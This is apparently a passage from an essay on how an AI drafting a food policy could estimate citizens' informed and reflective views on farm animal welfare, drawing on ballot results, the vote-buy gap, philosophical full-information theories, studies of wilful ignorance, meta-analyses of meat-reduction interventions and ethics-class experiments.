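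IP28 did not reach the November 2026 ballot. The campaign submitted 142,784 signatures, but state officials accepted only 104,262, about 13,000 fewer than it needed. The threshold was 6% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and reaching it depends on money and volunteers as well as public opinion. No other campaign in Oregon submitted signatures by the deadline that year. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how Oregonians would have voted. However, Ballotpedia also reports that 24 states protect the right to hunt and fish in their constitutions, which suggests that a ban on both would meet wide resistance.

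| Measure | What it did or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Banned small cages for laying hens | Passed, 63% in favour |
| California, 2018 | Banned the sale of eggs from caged hens | Passed, 61% in favour |
| Sioux Falls, 2022 | Would have banned new slaughterhouses in the city | Failed, 48% in favour |
| Oregon, 2026 | Would have outlawed hunting, fishing and slaughter for food | Too few signatures for a vote |

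These results fit the polls that described consequences. Voters accepted rules about how farmers keep hens, which made eggs more expensive but kept them on sale, and rejected proposals against slaughter. Four measures in three states can't establish a general rule, and the Sioux Falls campaign had little to do with animals. But the results give no reason to think that a ban on farming itself would win the large majorities that cage bans did.

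People who live among farms may vote against restrictions on them to protect local jobs, but the evidence is hard to interpret because farming regions also differ from others in their politics. Vukina and colleagues cite an analysis of local results from California's 2008 initiative and a 2016 Massachusetts initiative on farm animals. In both states, the measures got more support in places that voted more heavily for the Democratic presidential candidate. Ladak and Anthis's regional comparison doesn't control for politics. Measuring the effect of a local industry would require comparing places with similar politics but different amounts of farming.

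### The vote-buy gap

When Californians voted to ban small cages in 2008, between 90% and 95% of the eggs they bought came from hens in such cages, according to Lusk. In their account of the 2018 vote, Vukina and colleagues put cage-free eggs at 14% of consumption, which is 47 percentage points below the share of voters who backed the measure. This "vote-buy gap" is rough because it compares a share of voters with a share of eggs, and people who eat a lot of eggs count for more in the share of eggs.

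The gap between how people vote and what they buy also appears on issues other than animals. In 1976, 64% of Michigan voters supported mandatory deposits on drink containers, although returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft drink purchases.

Economists often explain such results by distinguishing what a person wants to buy for herself at a given price (her consumer preferences) from the rules she wants her society to have (her citizen preferences). Britton and Norwood describe earlier studies in which people answered questions about food safety and animal welfare differently depending on whether researchers had prompted them to think as consumers or as citizens.

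That distinction describes the gap but doesn't explain it. The main reason can't be that the people who vote for cage bans aren't the ones who buy eggs, since 94% of American households buy eggs, according to WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?*, an article in the poultry trade press.

Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, reproduced the gap between how people vote and what they buy in a laboratory. Participants chose a snack, using real money, then voted on whether to ban the snacks that contained eggs from caged hens. About 80% of those who had just chosen one of these snacks voted for the ban, according to *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, which reports the same work. Because the same people chose the snacks and voted, the result can't come from a difference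 between voters and shoppers.

The researchers then varied the procedure to test possible explanations, and found some support for two of them. Shoppers may wrongly believe they are already buying cage-free eggs, and people may vote as they think others do. The public also favours the first explanation. WATTAgNet's *Why don't consumers buy the eggs that they voted for?* reports that when Lusk asked the public to explain the Californian result, 59% of those who answered thought shoppers don't realise the hens live in cages. This only shows what people assume about other shoppers, but false beliefs about farms are common enough among shoppers to make the explanation plausible.

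The experiment did not support the explanation many economists would try first, that better treatment of hens is a public good. A public good benefits everyone who cares about it, no matter who pays. Vukina and colleagues still defend this explanation, and it shows how a person can buy one thing and vote for another without changing her mind.

### How a shopper can sensibly vote against her own purchase

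Suppose 10,001 shoppers in a town each buy a dozen eggs from caged hens. A cage-free dozen costs $2 more. One shopper, Anna, cares about hens a little, so each dozen that comes from cage-free hens is worth 1 cent to her, whoever buys it.

| Anna's decision | Cost to her | Dozens that become cage-free | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cage-free eggs herself | $2 | 1 | $0.01 |
| Choose a ban for everyone | $2 | 10,001 | $100.01 |

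Anna buys the cheap eggs and votes for the ban. Her values are the same in both cases, and neither choice is a mistake. If all shoppers feel as she does, each cage-free dozen is worth about $100 to the town as a whole, but no individual shopper will spend $2 on it.

Vukina and colleagues put this in general terms. Let *λ* be what it is worth to a person, in dollars, for one dozen to come from cage-free hens. Let *p*₁ be the price of ordinary eggs, *p*₂ the price of cage-free eggs, and *N*₁ the number of other people who buy ordinary eggs. A person buys cage-free eggs if

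*λ* > *p*₂ − *p*₁

and supports the ban if

*λ* > (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (1 + *N*₁)

In Anna's town, a person needs to value a cage-free dozen at more than $2 to buy one, but at only a fiftieth of a cent to vote for the ban. People who value it at an amount in between would vote for the ban but not buy the eggs, which contributes to the vote-buy gap.

This adds to the earlier problem with inferring values from purchases. A shopper who passes over free-range chicken may be acting against her own concern for the bird. But even if she is perfectly rational, her purchases show only what she would pay to improve one bird's life, not what she would pay if every bird's life improved.

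The model can reproduce the Californian figures. Suppose cage-free eggs cost $2 more per dozen (an invented figure), 39% of people care nothing about cages, and the rest value a cage-free dozen at an extra amount spread evenly between nothing and $2.60. In a large market, 61% would then vote for the ban and 14% of eggs would be cage-free. This is weak evidence for the model, because two adjustable numbers can be chosen to match almost any pair of results. Vukina and colleagues look for better evidence by matching Californian votes with retail egg purchases. They find that the gap between votes and purchases depends on the price difference and on how people's concern for animals varies, as their model predicts.

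There are two reasons to be cautious about the model. It assumes that Anna's concern grows in proportion to the number of eggs. If a complete end to cages were worth only $1 to her, however many hens it covered, she should vote no. The laboratory result also fits the model poorly, and the small size of an experimental group doesn't explain why. Under the model's formula, the gap reaches more than 90% of its full size with only ten other buyers of ordinary eggs, all else equal.

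Not all studies find a gap. Vukina and colleagues cite a 2007 survey by Carlsson and colleagues that found no significant difference between what people would pay for free-range eggs in the shop and what they would pay for a ban on battery cages. Most of the evidence for a gap outside real elections also comes from what people say they would buy or vote for.

### Do voters ignore the cost?

A less flattering interpretation is that people vote for cage bans because they don't think about how much more they would pay for eggs. The title of a WATTAgNet article asks whether voters know how much more cage-free eggs cost, and they have little reason to find out. Californians eat about 25 dozen eggs a year each, so an extra $2 a dozen would cost each person $50 a year. If a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, voting yes costs her an average of five thousandths of a cent,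 which even a slight pleasure in supporting a kind cause would outweigh.

Economists call it expressive voting when people vote for the satisfaction of taking a side. Voters may also want to think well of themselves. Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues (2023) studied this motive in *Self-Signaling in Voting*. During a Swiss campaign on an animal welfare initiative, they sent voters a message about evidence that good-hearted people tend to be good to animals.

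Producers also complain that voters require them to adopt methods that shoppers have shown they won't pay enough for. In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk reports that one of his colleagues called this an "unfunded mandate". The complaint is fair against a law that covers only local farms, since shops can buy from elsewhere. It is weaker against a ban on sales such as Proposition 12, under which shoppers who want eggs have to pay for cage-free ones.

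Californian election results can't easily show which reading is right. Under the public-good model, almost everyone in a large market who cares at all about hens will support the ban, whether cage-free eggs cost $1 more or $3 more. A higher price widens the gap between votes and purchases mainly because fewer people buy cage-free eggs. The result would look much the same if voters ignored the cost entirely, since a higher price would then reduce purchases but not votes.

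In the laboratory, a vote had a much better chance of deciding the result than in a state election, and most people who had chosen snacks with eggs from caged hens still voted to ban those snacks. This counts against the idea that people vote generously only because their vote won't matter, though the most they stood to lose was a snack. Californians also passed a stricter cage ban ten years after their first one. If they had bitterly regretted the first ban's costs, they would probably have voted differently, but the electorate had changed by then and many voters may not have connected egg prices with the law.

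In a survey on genetically modified food that Vukina and colleagues cite, people with low incomes supported regulation more than their own willingness to pay would suggest. They may have overlooked what regulation would cost them, or they may have wanted something they could not afford to buy alone. Which explanation is right matters for the food plan, because a rise in egg prices takes a larger share of a poor household's budget, and a majority vote can impose it on people who voted no.

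The votes on cages are still better evidence than polls about bans, and better than purchases for deciding which farming standards to require. They show which rule people prefer, but not how much they would pay for it. An AI drafting the food plan could reduce that uncertainty by asking citizens about specific rules and their prices, such as a ban on cages that adds $2 to a dozen eggs. It could then base minimum standards on the answers and use sales data to predict how many eggs people will buy at the new price. The AI would not have to decide that either votes or purchases alone show what people value.

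## What people would want if they knew how animals are farmed

People who vote on hen cages or buy pork chops act on what they believe about farms. If they wrongly believe that most pigs live outdoors, their votes and purchases may not reflect their informed preferences, meaning what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. To estimate those preferences, the AI drafting the food plan would first have to find out what citizens get wrong about farms.

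### Full-information theories

Some philosophers think that what is good for a person depends on what they would want with full information. Richard Brandt gave an influential version of this view in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on a choice. Nobody tells the person what to value, so any change in their desires has to come from facts and logic.

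Suppose a man likes bacon and knows little about pig farms. Brandt's theory counts his desire for bacon as irrational if it would fade after he had clearly pictured a sow's stall enough times while eating breakfast. If the desire would persist, the theory counts it as rational, regardless of how the sow lives.

Peter Railton proposed a different test in two 1986 papers, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*. He imagined a fully informed version of a person, who makes no errors of reasoning, and asked what this adviser would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse, so his informed self would want him to want clear fluids. What the adviser wants for the actual person can differ from what the adviser wants for himself. Someone who knew the plot of every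 novel might not want to read one, but could still want his uninformed self to read them.

Both theories mainly concern a person's own good, while the food plan depends on which rules people would want for animals. Brandt extended his theory to such questions by asking which moral code fully rational people would support for their own society. An AI could similarly ask which farming rules informed citizens would support. Yudkowsky's phrase "if we knew more" applies a similar condition to humanity as a whole.

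One difficulty is how vividly to present the facts. An accurate film of a hip replacement would put many patients off an operation they need. Footage from a slaughterhouse might have a similar effect even if the animals felt no pain. An AI that showed citizens a video of caged hens and a table of egg prices would favour the hens by its choice of medium. To treat both sides equally, it might also have to show a video of a family that can't afford eggs.

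The order in which people learn the facts also matters. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that some facts about a way of life can only be learned by living it, and that living one life changes how a person experiences the next. A city dweller can't find out what village life is like for someone who has known nothing else. Erasing the person's memory between lives would avoid this, but they would still have to make sense of all the memories together at the end. Someone who worked in a chicken shed and then lived on a very low income might judge cheap chicken differently from someone who did these things in the opposite order.

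Connie Rosati asked in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) why a person's fully informed self should have authority over their actual self. Becoming fully informed could change a person's character as well as their beliefs. If the informed version of a pig farmer turned out to be a vegan who found the farm disgusting, the farmer could fairly ask why he should defer to someone so unlike him, since knowing more facts doesn't guarantee caring about the right things.

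People do accept correction from better-informed versions of themselves in simple cases. Lonnie would give up the milk once he understood his illness, because he already wanted to feel better. This suggests a more modest test, in which information counts when it affects something the person already cares about. If a citizen thinks farmers should treat pigs well, believes that they do and then learns otherwise, she can recognise her new objection as her own. To apply this test, the AI would need to know how often citizens hold factual beliefs that matter by their own standards, but it would not need an adviser who had lived every possible life.

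### What people believe about farms

A majority of Americans with an opinion in the 2017 poll thought most farmed animals are treated well, although nearly all American livestock live on factory farms. Some of them may know how farmers keep chickens and think it acceptable. But *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) describes the public as largely uninformed, and even misinformed, about farm animal welfare, and attributes this to both the livestock industry's efforts and people's own avoidance of distressing information. Shoppers may also be wrong about particular products, as the snack experiment suggested for cage-free eggs.

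*The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) reports that in the United States, fewer than 3% of dairy cows producing milk have access to pasture, and between 98% and 99% of pigs have no access to the outdoors. Shoppers would also find it hard to guess some common practices from the milk or ham they buy. Dairy farmers usually take calves from their mothers within hours of birth, and pig farmers cut off part of pigs' tails to stop crowded pigs from biting them.

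Sheng and colleagues studied a newer source of misunderstanding, AI-generated pictures of farms. They generated 4,800 images with DALL-E 3, then ChatGPT's image generator. When they asked for "A dairy farm", every picture showed cows on pasture, and when they asked for "A pig farm", 99% showed pigs outdoors. When they asked for an image that "accurately represents the reality" of most such farms, 94% of the dairy farm pictures still showed cows on pasture, and 91% of the pig farm pictures still showed pigs outdoors.

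Much of this happened because GPT-4 rewrote each request in more detail before passing it to the image generator, often adding green fields and blue skies. ChatGPT's users couldn't see this step, which OpenAI had introduced partly to reduce bias in pictures of people. When the researchers added an instruction to use their words unchanged, 60% of the dairy pictures and 96% of the pig pictures showed animals indoors. The instruction did not stop the rewriting when they asked for an accurate picture, so users who asked for accuracy were still likely to get a picture of animals on pasture.

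The researchers also named particular countries in their requests. The table shows the results when they had switched off the rewriting.

| Farms | What the percentage counts | Pictures of "a farm" | Pictures of "a typical farm" | Real farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy, United States | Pasture | 4% | 10% | Under 3% |
| Dairy, Germany | Pasture | 6% | 15% | 5% (projection for 2025) |
| Dairy, New Zealand | Pasture | 29% | 57% | 99% |
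| Pigs, United States | Indoors only | 95% | 89% | 98–99% |
| Pigs, Spain | Indoors only | 84% | 75% | 94.9% |
| Pigs, Australia | Indoors only | 76% | 65% | About 90% |

The comparison is loose because one set of figures counts pictures and the other counts animals or farms, but it shows that the image generator could produce realistic pictures of American farms. With the rewriting on, at least 90% of the dairy pictures for each of the three countries showed pasture, which was accurate only for New Zealand.

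Sheng and colleagues call the result disinformation, a word they use for deliberate falsehood. But the study doesn't establish that anyone intended it, as IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* points out. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also replaced DALL-E 3 with newer image generators, which may draw farms differently. The effect on public beliefs is unknown because the researchers didn't study viewers, but it is probably small so far, since advertisements and children's books showed cows in meadows long before AI did.

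For the food plan, the more immediate danger is that an AI would use such pictures to inform citizens. If it generated an illustration of a typical pig farm and asked people whether they approved, it could record approval of a kind of farm that hardly exists. The AI should check its own material against production data, just as it would check citizens' beliefs.

### People who prefer not to know

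Some people have never come across the facts about farming, but others avoid them. Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017) surveyed 1,000 people in Oklahoma online for *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?* Depending on the question's wording, between 24% and 44% said they did not want to know how farmers raise pigs. The researchers suspect that the wording mattered because people prefer agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it.

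All respondents then chose between seeing a picture of how pregnant sows live on a typical farm and seeing a blank page. About a third chose the blank page, even though it didn't let them finish the survey sooner and some had to look at it for 10 or 20 seconds.

Most of those who didn't want to know said they trusted farmers or had more important things to think about. Only about a third said they feared feeling guilty about their food. But when the researchers asked the other respondents why people avoid such information, a large majority named guilt. Bell and colleagues think people hide unflattering motives when they describe themselves, and conclude that guilt probably motivates between one third and two thirds of those who avoid the information. The upper figure is doubtful, because people who want to know may judge those who don't too harshly.

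In the Netherlands, Onwezen and van der Weele (2016) found that about 27% of people admitted ignoring information about meat production, although they were concerned about human responsibility for it. Faunalytics' *Meat Eating And Strategic Ignorance*, which summarizes this research, distinguishes these "strategically ignorant" consumers from indifferent ones. Indifferent consumers don't feel responsible for the effects of meat production and don't try to learn about them. Strategically ignorant consumers accept that they and other meat eaters are responsible, but are willing to ignore the subject. Both groups report little inner conflict.

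A refusal to look can be a sign of concern. Bell and colleagues note that people at risk of Huntington's disease sometimes turn down a free and accurate test, and these people clearly care about the result. Similarly, someone who didn't care about pigs would have no reason to fear a photograph of one. For *Ambivalentie en strategische onwetenheid rond vlees*, Van der Weele and Ruissen (2013) interviewed fifteen Dutch consumers about what they did and didn't want to know about food, and concluded that strategic ignorance hides some of society's mixed feelings about meat. If so, sales figures understate how much people care about animals.

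But people may avoid a picture of a sow for other reasons. They may be squeamish, or expect someone to use the picture to press them to pay more for pork. Lusk, in *When consumers don't want to know*, adds that people have limited attention and may reasonably give it to something else. Bell and colleagues also assume that most people would rather look at a picture than at a blank page. If two thirds of respondents didn't care which they saw and chose at random, a third of all respondents would get the blank page without anyone avoiding the picture. Indifference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some people openly said they didn't want to know, but some of the third who got the blank page may not have been interested either way.

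Avoiding information about farming is weak evidence of concern for animals, so an AI should not assume that everyone who avoids it privately opposes factory farming. The AI could learn more from the reasons people give. If someone avoids the information because she trusts farmers to give sows room to turn around, the AI can check whether they do. If they keep sows in stalls too narrow for that, her trust doesn't amount to approval of the stalls.

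An AI could respect a person's wish not to know and still estimate her informed preference, since Railton's adviser can know about the stalls without describing them to her. But the AI would have to predict her reaction from how people who agreed to look reacted, and people who refuse may well react differently.

### What information does to eating habits

Researchers have given people leaflets, articles and films about farm animals and then recorded what they ate or planned to eat. In the largest analysis of these appeals to animal welfare, Mathur and colleagues combined the results of 100 studies from 34 articles, with 24,817 participants in total. Many of the materials described or showed conditions on factory farms, such as sows with infected sores from rubbing against the bars of their stalls. Most took less than five minutes to read or watch.

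The average risk ratio was 1.22, which means that people who saw the material were 22% more likely than the comparison group to eat little meat, or to say that they did or would. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison group did so, about 61 of every 100 would after seeing the material.

Most of this evidence is self-reported, and someone who has just read a leaflet about suffering pigs can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear. 57% of the studies measured how much meat people intended to eat, 41% measured what they reported eating, and only two studies directly measured what people ate or bought. When Mathur and colleagues left out the studies of intentions, the risk ratio fell to 1.11, with a margin of error that included no effect. About half of the studies also measured the outcome immediately, before people could go back to their habits.

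Later trials tried to avoid these problems. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat*, tested a film in three randomised experiments. In the first, they asked about meat consumption 12 days later and took steps to stop participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The results differed enough from previous studies that the researchers ran a second experiment to find out why. *Changing Hearts and Plates* reports a trial whose main measure didn't rely on self-reports. Students at an American college received either a leaflet asking them to stop eating meat for the animals' sake or one that didn't mention diet. The researchers then tracked what the students bought in the dining halls, using records of more than 200,000 purchases.

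*Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) combined randomised trials from 41 studies with about 87,000 participants. The trials tested 112 ways of getting people to eat fewer animal products, and measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began. The paper reports effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups by the normal spread among people.

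| Analysis | What it counts | Average effect | Value if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathur and colleagues, all studies | Intended, reported or observed behaviour | Risk ratio 1.22 (1.13 to 1.33) | 1 |
| Mathur and colleagues, without intentions | Reported or observed behaviour | Risk ratio 1.11 (0.98 to 1.26) | 1 |
| Green and colleagues, all interventions | Consumption at least a day later | Standardised difference 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0 |
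| Green and colleagues, welfare appeals | Consumption at least a day later | Standardised difference 0.03 | 0 |
| Green and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | Consumption at least a day later | Standardised difference 0.01 (−0.014 to 0.033) | 0 |

Suppose people eat an average of ten meals with meat a week, with a standard deviation of four. An effect of 0.07 standard deviations would then mean eating about one fewer every three and a half weeks. An effect of 0.03, the average for welfare appeals, would mean about one fewer every eight weeks. The last row allows for the possibility that researchers are more likely to publish trials that worked.

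Green and colleagues also found a larger effect (0.25) in trials of interventions meant only to reduce consumption of red and processed meat. Such interventions could harm more animals, because people who give up beef may eat more chicken, and it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research papers, commissioned two evaluations of the analysis, and both were critical overall (Reinstein, Capitán and Jan, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). In one, Jan (2025, *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*) objected that Green and colleagues handled missing data badly, excluded small studies unnecessarily and guessed too often when they calculated effect sizes. For example, when a paper reported only that an intervention had no significant effect, they entered the effect as 0.01.

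These faults make the exact figures unreliable, but they probably don't hide a large effect. When Green and colleagues added 22 studies that narrowly missed their standards, the average effect rose to 0.2, and some of the biggest effects came from small studies or ones that measured the outcome immediately. In an earlier meta-analysis, nine of the ten largest effects came from studies of attitudes or intentions. A leaflet or film probably changes what people say they will eat more than what they eat.

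### Why eating habits don't show informed approval

These trials measured what people ate, and information can change what someone thinks of a farming practice without changing their diet. The results therefore don't show that people who learn about factory farming are fine with it.

Anna, the shopper in the earlier example, could buy cage-free eggs for an extra $2 a dozen. Suppose she cares nothing about hens until a film about cages makes each cage-free dozen worth 50 cents to her. She keeps buying the cheap eggs, because 50 cents is less than $2, so a trial that tracked her shopping would show no effect. But she would now vote to ban cages, because in her town she only has to value each cage-free dozen at more than a fiftieth of a cent to support a ban.

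These trials would also miss some changes in shopping. A man who switches from standard pork to pork from pigs kept outdoors, and eats as much as before, has acted on what he learned, but a trial that measures how much meat people eat would record no change. One would expect this kind of switch from people who object to how farmers keep animals but not to eating them.

People who watch a film about factory farming and carry on as before may now strongly oppose it but keep to their habits, or they may have thought about the animals and decided that they don't matter much. The larger effects on intentions don't settle which, because they could reflect real disapproval or a wish to please the researcher. Both meta-analyses selected studies that measured eating, buying or related intentions, so they don't show what informed people think of farming rules.

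A study of informed approval would take a random sample of citizens and assign some of them to learn how farmers keep animals. Its footage should come from randomly chosen farms, since a campaign group would film the worst sheds and an industry body would film the best. The material should also cover food prices, farmers' incomes and the alternatives. Participants would then vote on specific rules with stated costs, such as a ban on sow stalls that raises the price of pork by a given amount. To give the vote consequences, the researchers could supply participants with food for several months and apply the winning rule to it.

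Such a study could also test the philosophers' objections. Some participants might read a plain description while others watched a film, and the study could vary whether they learned about the farms or the prices first. If all the groups voted similarly, vividness and order would matter little for this question. If 80% of those who saw the film supported a ban but only 50% of those who read the description did, the AI would have to decide which presentation should count, and it couldn't do so from the facts alone.

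The meta-analysis of welfare appeals provides a little evidence on vividness. Studies with graphic material had effects about 10% larger than the others, but the margin of error included no difference. The studies also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show the effect of graphic material alone.

If the study dropped people who refuse to watch the footage, it would measure only the views of those willing to learn. The researchers could instead offer some of the refusers, chosen at random, extra money to watch, and see whether they vote differently from people who watched willingly. The researchers would also have to present facts without moral arguments, unlike a university ethics class on eating animals, which provides both.

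Finally, the researchers could ask participants several months later whether they stood by their votes. A voter might say that the film had upset her and she no longer agreed with her vote, or that she had always thought this way about pigs but had been wrong about how they lived. Only the second answer would give the AI good reason to treat her informed vote as a better guide to her values than her earlier one.

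## What people conclude after moral reflection

Learning how farmers keep sows can change what a person wants without changing her principles. Moral reflection can change her principles too, and an AI that follows citizens' reflective views has to predict what they would conclude after such reflection. Researchers have looked for evidence among students who have just studied the ethics of eating meat and among philosophers who specialize in ethics.

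### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described a method of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point "reflective equilibrium". A person starts with her judgments about particular cases and looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them. She repeats this until her principles and judgments fit together.

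The citizen described earlier thinks it wrong to confine a dog in a narrow crate for life but accepts this for a sow. She might try the principle that the more an animal can suffer, the better people must treat it. If she believes that pigs suffer as much as dogs, this principle explains her judgment about the dog but conflicts with the one about the sow. She could change her mind about sows, or she could adopt a different principle, that people owe more to animals they have taken into their homes. That principle fits both judgments, but it also implies that people owe less to a stray dog than to a pet, which she may not accept.

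Norman Daniels argued in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979) that a person should do more than make her existing beliefs consistent, since consistent beliefs can still be prejudices. In a "wide" equilibrium, she has also considered rival principles, the philosophical arguments for them and relevant theories about people and society.

Rawls excluded some judgments from the start, including those people make when they are upset or stand to gain from the answer. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most people's view that eating meat is fine, because they enjoy eating it. But vegetarians have a stake too, since few would want to learn that they had given up meat for no good reason.

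Reflection can affect a person's moral judgment, behavior and support for policies, but these needn't change together. A student might decide factory farming is wrong and vote to ban it but keep buying burgers, or give up burgers but still think the state should leave farmers alone. The food plan depends mostly on which policies people support, but the experiments measured judgment and behavior.

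### Students who studied the ethics of eating meat

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether an ordinary ethics class changes what students do outside it. The researchers divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. These students could also watch an 11-minute video with footage from factory farms. The control group did the same kind of work on the ethics of charitable giving.

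Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected the first group to buy substantially less meat. Their fellow researcher Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because he had found that ethics professors behave much like other professors.

About a week after the class, 1,032 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat ethics group, 43% agreed that "eating the meat of factory farmed animals is unethical", compared with 29% of the control group. The groups differed less in what they planned to eat. In the meat ethics group, 42% planned to choose vegetarian food or meat that didn't come from factory farms when it was available, compared with 37% of the control group.

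The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students bought on campus. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat ethics group and stayed at 52% in the control group. Many students seem to have cut down slightly on meat. The receipts showed only one student who clearly switched to a vegetarian diet after the class.

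This is a larger change than information campaigns usually produce, and it lasted at least several weeks. One reason for caution is that students were assigned to groups close to randomly in the spring courses but more haphazardly in the autumn ones. Another is that the researchers hadn't planned to use the receipts, so they could not register that analysis in advance.

The measure the researchers had planned showed no effect. They gave every student a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, but only a third used it. Among those who did, 10% in each group bought something vegetarian or vegan. With so few vouchers used, the true difference could be as large as about six percentage points in either direction. Nina Strohminger, a psychologist who commented on the study for Scientific American, said she could not rule out an unknown difference between the groups. If the effect was real, she thought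 another nudge might reverse it.

### What changed the students' minds

The experiment could not show whether Rachels's argument persuaded the students. All the teaching assistants who taught meat ethics were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The share of students who called factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27% to 59%, depending on who taught them. Schwitzgebel suspected that social influence mattered most and argument least, while his co-authors thought reason might have played a bigger role.

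*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second experiment, designed to separate these causes. All 730 students read and discussed Rachels's article, but only about half saw the video. Most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians.

Before the class, 37% of the students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and afterwards 54% did. The video made no detectable difference to their opinions, so the change didn't depend on shocking footage. Every student in this experiment studied meat ethics, so the questionnaire had no control group. But the 17-point rise is close to the 14-point difference in the first experiment, which had a control group.

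For purchases, the researchers used 226 students from outside the three courses as a comparison group. The table shows all food purchases, including snacks.

| Experiment | Group | Contained meat before | Contained meat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Meat ethics, optional video | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| First | Charity ethics | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| Second | Meat ethics with video | 29.6% | 20.9% |
| Second | Meat ethics without video | 29.8% | 25.1% |
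| Second | Students outside the courses | 30.7% | 30.4% |

The video may have made the drop in meat purchases larger, but the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students, too few to be sure. The drop among students who didn't see the video was barely statistically significant. Students with vegetarian teaching assistants cut their meat purchases by about as much as students with meat-eating ones, so the assistants' diets probably weren't the main cause.

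Classmates may have had more influence. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did. The share ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another, much more variation than chance would produce. In one group, a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. An AI that treated these pledges as the result of careful thought would mistake some conformity for reflection.

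Both experiments also fell short of what Daniels had in mind, because the assigned reading argued for only one side. The teaching assistants presented objections in the discussion, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues say this is normal practice when most students are likely to reject the reading's conclusion. But a student who reads one side in a professional philosopher's essay and hears the other in a conversation hasn't weighed them on equal terms. The results are better evidence of how people respond to a good argument against factory-farmed meat than of what they would conclude after hearing the best case for each side.

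Even after this one-sided reading, 57% of the meat ethics group in the first experiment did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. The students were young Californians, many of whom had probably heard arguments for vegetarianism before. An AI can't infer from their answers that most citizens of another country would come to condemn eating such meat.

### Judgment, purchases and time

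The students' opinions were a poor guide to what they bought. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking factory-farmed meat unethical and buying less meat was 0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2% of the variation between students. In the second, meat was in 20% of purchases by students who called it unethical and 26% of purchases by those who didn't. Some students may have bought less meat without changing their moral views, perhaps because ham had become less appealing. An AI that inferred moral views from purchases alone would therefore misjudge how many people had changed their minds.

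It is unclear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante with 215 students at Occidental College. Economics classes heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health, and the share of these students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, but returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. However, Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025) report in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* that a follow-up study by Jalil and colleagues found a drop of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years.

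Hankins and colleagues ran two small experiments at British universities. In the first, 73% of people who watched a video about the environmental effects of animal farming used a food voucher for a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29% of those who watched a video about renewable energy. Only 39 people took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the second, 102 students watched the environmental video, the energy video or one about the ethics of animal farming, then chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who saw either farming video chose the vegan meal, and nobody who saw the energy video did. Neither farming video had a statistically significant effect on its own, so the experiment provides little evidence about moral arguments in particular.

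Someone who returns to her old eating habits may still hold her new opinion. The Riverside researchers surveyed students' opinions within about a week of the class, so nobody knows how many still held their new view a year later. This matters because a reflective view should survive further thought. If a student drops it after hearing a few objections from her family, she probably hadn't reached reflective equilibrium.

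### What professional ethicists think and eat

Ethicists have had years to consider the objections. In 2009, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 American ethics professors, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors outside philosophy. Participants rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a scale from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good), then reported what they ate. The table gives the results from *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011).

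| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Average rating (5 is neutral) | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals with mammal meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate no mammals at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |

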